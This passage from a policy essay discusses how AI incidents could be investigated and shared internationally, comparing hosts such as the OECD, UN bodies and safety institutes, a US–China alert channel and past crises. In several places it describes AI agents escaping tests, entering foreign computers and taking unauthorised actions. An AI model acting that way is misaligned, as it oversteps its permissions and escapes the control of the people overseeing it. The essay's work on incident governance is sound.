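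**Evidence.** The investigators would first order the developer to preserve its logs, the agents' tools and a working copy of the model. They would then examine the model on offline computers at the developer's premises, so that they could rerun the task without taking the weights away. They would also need their own analysis tools. Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they left much of it to one of OpenAI's own models, which made errors they did not catch for some time.

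**Witnesses.** Investigators should be able to question managers as well as researchers, without the company choosing who attends. A US statute published by GovInfo lets the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, hold hearings, take evidence under oath and compel witnesses to appear. An AI investigator would need similar powers to learn why someone approved a test, as well as what the AI agents did in it.

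Some evidence will concern models that armed forces use, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. Governments should give a group of investigators security clearance in advance, because vetting can take months and logs may not last that long. Few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer, so investigators would also have to declare their past employers and shareholdings.

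The developer should see a draft of the report and be able to correct errors, but the investigators should decide what to publish. They could withhold trade secrets and dangerous details, and include the same kind of redaction statement that METR negotiated. As in aviation, the investigators should explain causes and leave punishment to others.

**Repairs.** The developer would answer each recommendation by a fixed date, and the investigators would later test the repairs. The agent in the grid example misread its work order in about 3% of replays, an error rate that a hundred replays would usually reveal. To be 95% confident that the repaired agent's rate is below 0.1%, investigators would need about 3,000 replays without an error. The wording of the orders should preferably vary, so that the company cannot pass the test by correcting only the abbreviation the agent misread.

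Investigators could also come from the industry. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure each other through a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Members would have to help pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to be strict. But they are also competitors and might all prefer not to examine a practice they share.

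### Investigations across borders

The body described above would be national, but an incident may cause harm abroad. Few governments will let foreign investigators into a laboratory that they regard as a security asset. Hoefer notes that a senior Pentagon official is designing the US process for incident reports, so information about serious incidents may be kept close to military secrets from the start. Other countries could take part in three ways.

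| Arrangement | What other countries get | What the host country risks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint team | Direct access to the evidence and a share in the conclusions | Exposure of the model, the safeguards and any military use |
| National investigators with foreign observers | A chance to check the process and ask questions | Limited exposure, depending on what the observers may see |
| Shared summary | The cause and the precautions to take | Little, because the host decides what to include |

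A joint team would produce the most credible findings, but it is realistic only between close allies, or after a disaster so large that the host country needs others to believe its account. A joint team from the United States and China is hard to imagine at present.

Observers suit an incident with a known foreign victim. After the Medicare breach, for instance, an Australian observer could have watched American investigators search OpenAI's logs for Australian data and seen every record that concerned the portal. The observer would not have needed access to the model's weights for this, and could also have asked why the company took so long to write to Australia.

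Summaries are the easiest to agree on and would probably be enough for most near misses. Nuclear power already has a layered system of this kind. Wei and Heim explain that the IAEA generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before it joins the international one. The national system can then pass on only the reports that other countries can learn from.

Readers of a summary cannot tell what the host left out. A partial remedy, suggested by METR's redaction statement, is to have an observer read the full report and state publicly whether the summary omits anything that would change its conclusions. Both the host and the summary's readers would need to trust the observer, who could perhaps come from a third country. The host would then reveal its secrets to one person instead of forty governments. It might still refuse, but those governments would learn something from the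 refusal.

Legal protection also has to apply across borders. An American safe harbour does not bind a court in Country C, where the patient on the ventilator died. If American officials sent the company's report there, the family's lawyers might obtain it and use it in full. Companies would soon write every report with the least protective country that might receive it in mind. Governments that exchange reports would therefore also need to promise to honour each other's safe harbours, though they could keep their own right to investigate what the company did.

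## Who would run an international incident system

Governments that exchange incident reports and honour each other's safe harbours still need somebody to receive the reports, keep them secret and decide who else should see them. The candidates are the OECD, a UN body, the network of national AI safety institutes, a small group of willing states, and a new organisation. Governments started several overlapping projects in the autumn of 2026, but they have not decided who would hold the reports.

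### What governments have begun

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked governments and regional organisations for common standards and more transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They did not include handling incident reports among the institution's suggested tasks.

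News reports differ on how many countries signed, partly because the statement stayed open to others. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's text of 22 September lists 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. But Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

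At an online meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what to share, test secure ways to exchange it, and only then consider a wider framework. Wong argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while the businesses and governments that use them run into failures and near misses that may not trigger any reporting rule. This would be a learning system, so in the grid example, the power company in Country A could report the command its engineer had cancelled, although nobody was hurt.

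France, Britain and Japan joined a different declaration, signed in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. They commit to early warning systems and see value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. They promise only to explore whether a possible "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it might cover. The wording changed as governments joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), an earlier copy with six states, calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch copy adds verification.

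Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The declaration covers reports from companies to governments as well as reports between governments, so a British or Japanese official could hear about an escaped AI agent from its American developer even if the US government reported nothing. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

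### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have been holding their own talks. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the proposal as a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, adds that the two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

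*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same sentence about the channel from both governments. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". The difference may be only in wording. But if American officials came to use "SI", or "super intelligence", for only the most advanced models, China might consider an accident with an ordinary agent reportable when the United States did not.

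Nobody has publicly defined a reportable incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the U.S.-China channel, what would trigger an alert or what either government should do after receiving one. Bessent described the channel as one the countries were still establishing.

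The dialogue was due to meet again in November, but by the 17th the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of that meeting, which mentions human involvement in military decisions but not the incident channel. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

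China has its own reasons to want the channel. In the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor explains that Beijing worries about American firms developing powerful cyber tools that China cannot obtain but that could be used against its networks. Yet rivalry between the two countries still hampers cooperation. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and described an American lead as the best defence.

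Suppose an American developer's agent escapes during a test and enters the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it is an attack. The American government could prevent retaliation by telling them that nobody ordered the intrusion and how to stop the agent. But an American spy agency that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical event for an attack. Shared criteria would help only partly, because Beijing would also want evidence, such as an extract from the developer's logs. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what evidence they could send without exposing secrets.

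Even a channel that worked perfectly would leave other countries uninformed. If the same agent had entered a port in Kenya, neither government would have promised to tell Kenya.

### How the five hosts compare

The network of AI safety institutes connects national bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries, including the United States, founded it with the EU in 2024. China, which has its own counterpart, was not a founding member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

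| Host | US and China | Technical skill | Secrecy | Speed | Legitimacy | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | US in, China out | Strong on definitions and data, weak on frontier models | Fair | Slow, because members decide by consensus | High among rich democracies, lower elsewhere | Steady contributions from members |
| UN body | Both | Expert advisers, but no incident staff | Poor with 193 members | Slow | Highest | Uncertain |
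| Network of institutes | US in, China out | Strongest | Fair to good | Fast during office hours | Limited to a few countries | National budgets |
| Willing states | Neither so far | Varies, but several have institutes | Good while the group is small | Fast once the rules exist | Limited, but can grow | Small contributions would be enough |
| New organisation | Depends on the agreement | Would have to recruit | Members could design it in | Years to set up, possibly fast afterwards | Depends on who leads it | None yet |

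Only the UN already has both the United States and China as members, and even there American support is doubtful. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI, with China in favour and the United States against. The panel summarises evidence once a year and is not allowed to tell states what to do. The Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets briefly once a year, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel could use incident records, and the dialogue gives countries without AI companies a chance to be heard, but neither could pass on a warning overnight.

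The OECD could get around its membership problem, because it has hosted bodies with separate memberships before. Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency within the OECD in 1974 to share oil in an emergency. China has been associated with that agency since 2015 without joining the OECD. Russia, also without joining the OECD, became a member of its nuclear agency in 2013, though the other members suspended it after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI incident unit could work the same way, if China were willing to send reports to an organisation it did not help found.

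The OECD has also done most of the groundwork, including the definitions, the reporting form and the news-based monitor. In December 2025, The Future Society held the Athens Roundtable in London for more than 140 officials, executives and researchers. Part of its agenda was based on an expert workshop on AI incidents within the OECD's network. But OECD analysts mostly compare policies and statistics, so they would have trouble judging whether a developer's account of an escaped AI agent made technical sense.

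The institutes have staff who could judge that, and some have tested unreleased models. NIST, which houses the American institute, already accepts voluntary reports of control incidents. However, an institute can itself be involved in an incident, as the British one was when an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions during its test. In such a case, the network would have to investigate one of its own members. The Paris Declaration mentions the network only as a way to make evaluations comparable, and its section on incidents names no host.

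The grid example shows that the hosts differ in speed and reach. The company's first alert is ready at 06:00 UTC on 3 March. The OECD could add it to a database that morning, but nobody there has the job of telephoning power companies. If the institute in Country B received the alert, its staff could call colleagues they know, but a country without an institute might hear nothing. A UN office could reach all six countries, including any that were hostile to Country B. A group of willing states would probably be quickest, as long as all six countries belonged to it, because it could use the duty officers their cyber agencies already employ.

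An incident desk staffed at all hours would cost each country relatively little. Keeping one person on duty takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. Keeping two on duty would take ten. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $2 million, or about $95,000 for each of the 21 countries in the September statement. A laboratory that could rerun incidents on frontier models would cost far more, which is a good reason to borrow the institutes' specialists and computers.

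Legitimacy affects the quality of the information as well as the politics. Wong's pilot relies on users, and most countries use frontier models but don't build them. A hospital in Kenya has little reason to report its near misses to a system that never sends a warning back. A small group could start without most of the world, but it should give each reporting country something useful in return, such as the alerts that concern it.

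### Where incident reports fit among larger plans

Several proposals for international AI institutions are much more ambitious than an incident desk. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the argument for acting internationally, describe four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to make AI safer.

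Incident reports would be useful to all four institutions. The commission could weigh them as evidence, the safety project could try to explain the failures, and the governance organisation could revise a standard when the same safeguard had failed at three companies. But an organisation that checks compliance would be a poor choice to collect reports of near misses, because companies might fear being penalised for what they disclosed. American pilots report their near misses to NASA rather than the FAA for the same reason.

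Trager, Harack and colleagues approach the problem through trade in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organisation would certify countries, not companies, in three steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards and audits whether a country's regulators enforce them on the companies based there.
2. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified ones.
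3. They also restrict exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.

If reporting serious incidents were one of the standards, companies could lose their foreign customers if their government hid incidents. Members would enforce the standard themselves, and no inspector would have to enter a laboratory. This is a stronger penalty than the nuclear or health warning systems can impose. The plan is weakest against the countries that matter most, because they are so large. A ban by 21 countries on everything made with American AI would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the United States, so Washington would have no reason to believe the threat. The plan also leaves out military AI, as its title suggests.

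An AI counterpart to the IAEA would rely on inspections, which are of little use for noticing incidents. The IAEA's lesser-known system for sharing lessons from incidents at nuclear power plants is more relevant. The IAEA runs it jointly with the OECD's nuclear agency, which shows that two organisations can manage one set of reports.

The UN advisory body's 2024 report was more cautious than all of these. The General Assembly has since acted on two of the report's seven recommendations by creating the panel and the dialogue. The Security Council also held a meeting on AI in September 2026. The advisers had left open the possibility of a stronger institution if the risks became more acute. The agent incidents of 2026 are arguably the kind of change they had in mind, but those incidents do not show which powers such an institution should have.

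### The case against a new organisation

A new organisation might duplicate existing reporting systems. A company whose agent breaks out of a test may already report to the EU's AI Office, three American agencies and, from January, officials in New York. If the Paris mechanism and the Singapore pilot also went ahead, each with its own form, the company's lawyers might send every recipient the same short, cautious statement. Wong urged governments to build on existing efforts largely for this reason. A new body could reduce this duplication by accepting copies of reports that companies had already filed, but governments tend to want reports on their own forms.

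Secrecy is a more serious objection. As with the cryptography weaknesses, American intelligence officials would probably keep the details of an attack from any office abroad, though they might share advice on how to defend against it. If they would not share even that advice, choosing a different host would not solve the problem.

Any host would also lack enforcement powers, as the IAEA and the WHO do, so governments should expect modest results. A new body can offer a specific promise from its members, with a named official who has to keep it. Australia had no such official to call when it wanted to know about the Medicare portal.

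Rivalry between the United States and China could cause a new organisation to fail before it opened. The United States would distrust one led by China, such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China has proposed, and China would distrust one made up of American allies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by EconoTimes, thinks the two countries might begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That kind of exchange needs a direct line that officials on both sides trust more than it needs a new organisation.

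The strongest objection to an international body is that it could take too long to set up. Diplomats could easily spend five years on a treaty, and by then the models it was meant to cover would be several generations old. This is a serious problem for a large organisation with inspectors and a founding treaty, but much less of one for a desk of ten people that ministers could set up by signing a memorandum.

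### Whether a crisis would open the way

In March 2026 Chatham House argued that a serious AI crisis could make governments accept measures they now refuse, and that states and companies should have agreements drafted and ready to sign before then. Past crises give this argument some support.

| Crisis | What governments agreed afterwards | Time taken | What they already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A direct line between Washington and Moscow | 8 months | Earlier proposals for such a line |
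| Oil embargo, October 1973 | International Energy Agency | 13 months | The OECD and its oil committee |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on early notification | 5 months | IAEA guidelines on the same subject from 1985 |
| SARS, global alert in March 2003 | New International Health Regulations | 26 months | A revision under way since 1995 |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's banks | 7 months | A weaker forum created in 1999 |
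| COVID-19, emergency in January 2020 | Amended health regulations | Over 4 years | The regulations of 2005 |

The nuclear case fits Chatham House's advice best. More than a year before Chernobyl, the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on which releases to report and what information to exchange. The Soviet Union did not follow them, but after the explosion negotiators were able to turn much of their content into a treaty within months. The Financial Stability Board was likewise a stronger version of a forum that finance ministries already knew.

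Preparation isn't enough. The health regulations of 2005 had been under revision for eight years when SARS appeared, and governments still needed two more years to agree on them. After COVID-19, governments had a working organisation and detailed rules, but they disagreed about who was to blame, and the United States rejected the result. An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than Chernobyl. If an American AI agent caused a disaster in Asia, the victims might want compensation, and American officials might suspect an attacker was involved.

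The table also leaves out the crises after which nothing happened. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died, but the attacks did not revive the negotiations on inspectors for the Biological Weapons Convention. The six successful cases can therefore show that a crisis sometimes helps, but not how often.

The Hugging Face breach was a small test of the theory. Within four months it had helped to produce two declarations and a proposal for a pilot, which is quick by diplomatic standards, but none of them requires a state to tell another state anything. Perhaps a frightening incident without casualties leads only to statements of intent, and governments will accept binding promises only after a much worse one.

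Governments can prepare now and leave the hardest decision for later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, recommend that Washington and Beijing develop a habit of talking before they need it. The officials who run the Paris mechanism or the US–China channel could rehearse an alert every few months, using an invented case like the grid agent. They could also settle the routine parts of a future agreement, such as the alert form, the list of emergencies, the contact points and the treatment of reports in foreign courts. In a crisis, ministers would then only have to decide the politically difficult question of whether alerts should be compulsory.

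### The three-question test for alerts

Alerts need cooperation between states. The agent in the grid example runs in six countries, and operators in five of them cannot see what happened in the sixth.

An international incident system also needs a small standing body. If 21 countries had to warn each other directly, they would need to maintain 210 separate links, while a central desk would need 21. The desk would also call countries that had not replied and withdraw warnings that proved wrong. States could rotate these duties, as they do the presidencies of many informal groups, but they would then have to hand over the contacts and working habits every year.

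It is less clear whether the body must be new. National cyber agencies have duty officers and secure lines, and they can handle warnings about attacks. They are less prepared for a control incident, in which there may be no attacker and responders must quickly decide which permissions to withdraw from which version of an agent. The institutes can work that out but have no staff on duty at night, and the US–China channel serves only two countries. A joint desk would fill this gap. It would count as a new international body, but it could use the cyber agencies' secure lines, the institutes' specialists and the OECD's offices.

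The willing states are the most likely founders. They should leave places for the United States and China and accept alerts from companies in the meantime. That arrangement is fragile because the US government could require American developers to get its approval before sending any warning abroad. The companies consulted it before they disclosed the cryptography weaknesses. Even if the United States never joined, the desk would be much more useful with a written American promise not to delay protective advice.

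### The three-question test for learning

The need for cooperation is less obvious when the aim is to learn from incidents, since a large country could study its own. But it could miss a pattern that shows up only in pooled reports, as the statistical method that medicines regulators use illustrates. Suppose that each of the six countries in the grid example would normally expect one report a year of a certain agent giving an unauthorised command, and that each receives three. With the measure used for VigiBase, the bottom of the plausible range for each country is about −0.9, so analysts could not rule out chance and would not flag the agent. Together the countries have 18 reports where they expected six. The ratio of actual to expected reports is the same, but the bottom of the range rises to about 0.7, and analysts would flag the agent.

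A standing body is necessary to maintain the database and the common categories for years, but it doesn't have to be new. The OECD could hold the records and the institutes could analyse the difficult ones, much as the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency share their system. The OECD would have to let non-members take part and add a confidential store for near misses, since its present monitor collects only what journalists have published. Singapore's pilot could test both changes with a few countries before anyone else had to commit money.

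China's absence would damage incident reporting less than it would damage alerts. Many Chinese models are open, so companies in other countries run them and could report how they fail. The institutes could also test copies themselves. But other countries could not learn from outside what happens during training and internal tests at Chinese developers. American companies found their worst incidents of 2026 in their own training and internal tests.

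If one office sends the alerts and another studies the reports, each needs the other's information. Giving every incident a shared reference number would be a simple start. The alert desk would pass on all its cases once they were over, including false alarms, and could ask the analysts within minutes whether anyone had reported a similar near miss. Companies would have to know about this link before they filed anything, because a near miss reported in confidence might later prompt an alert.
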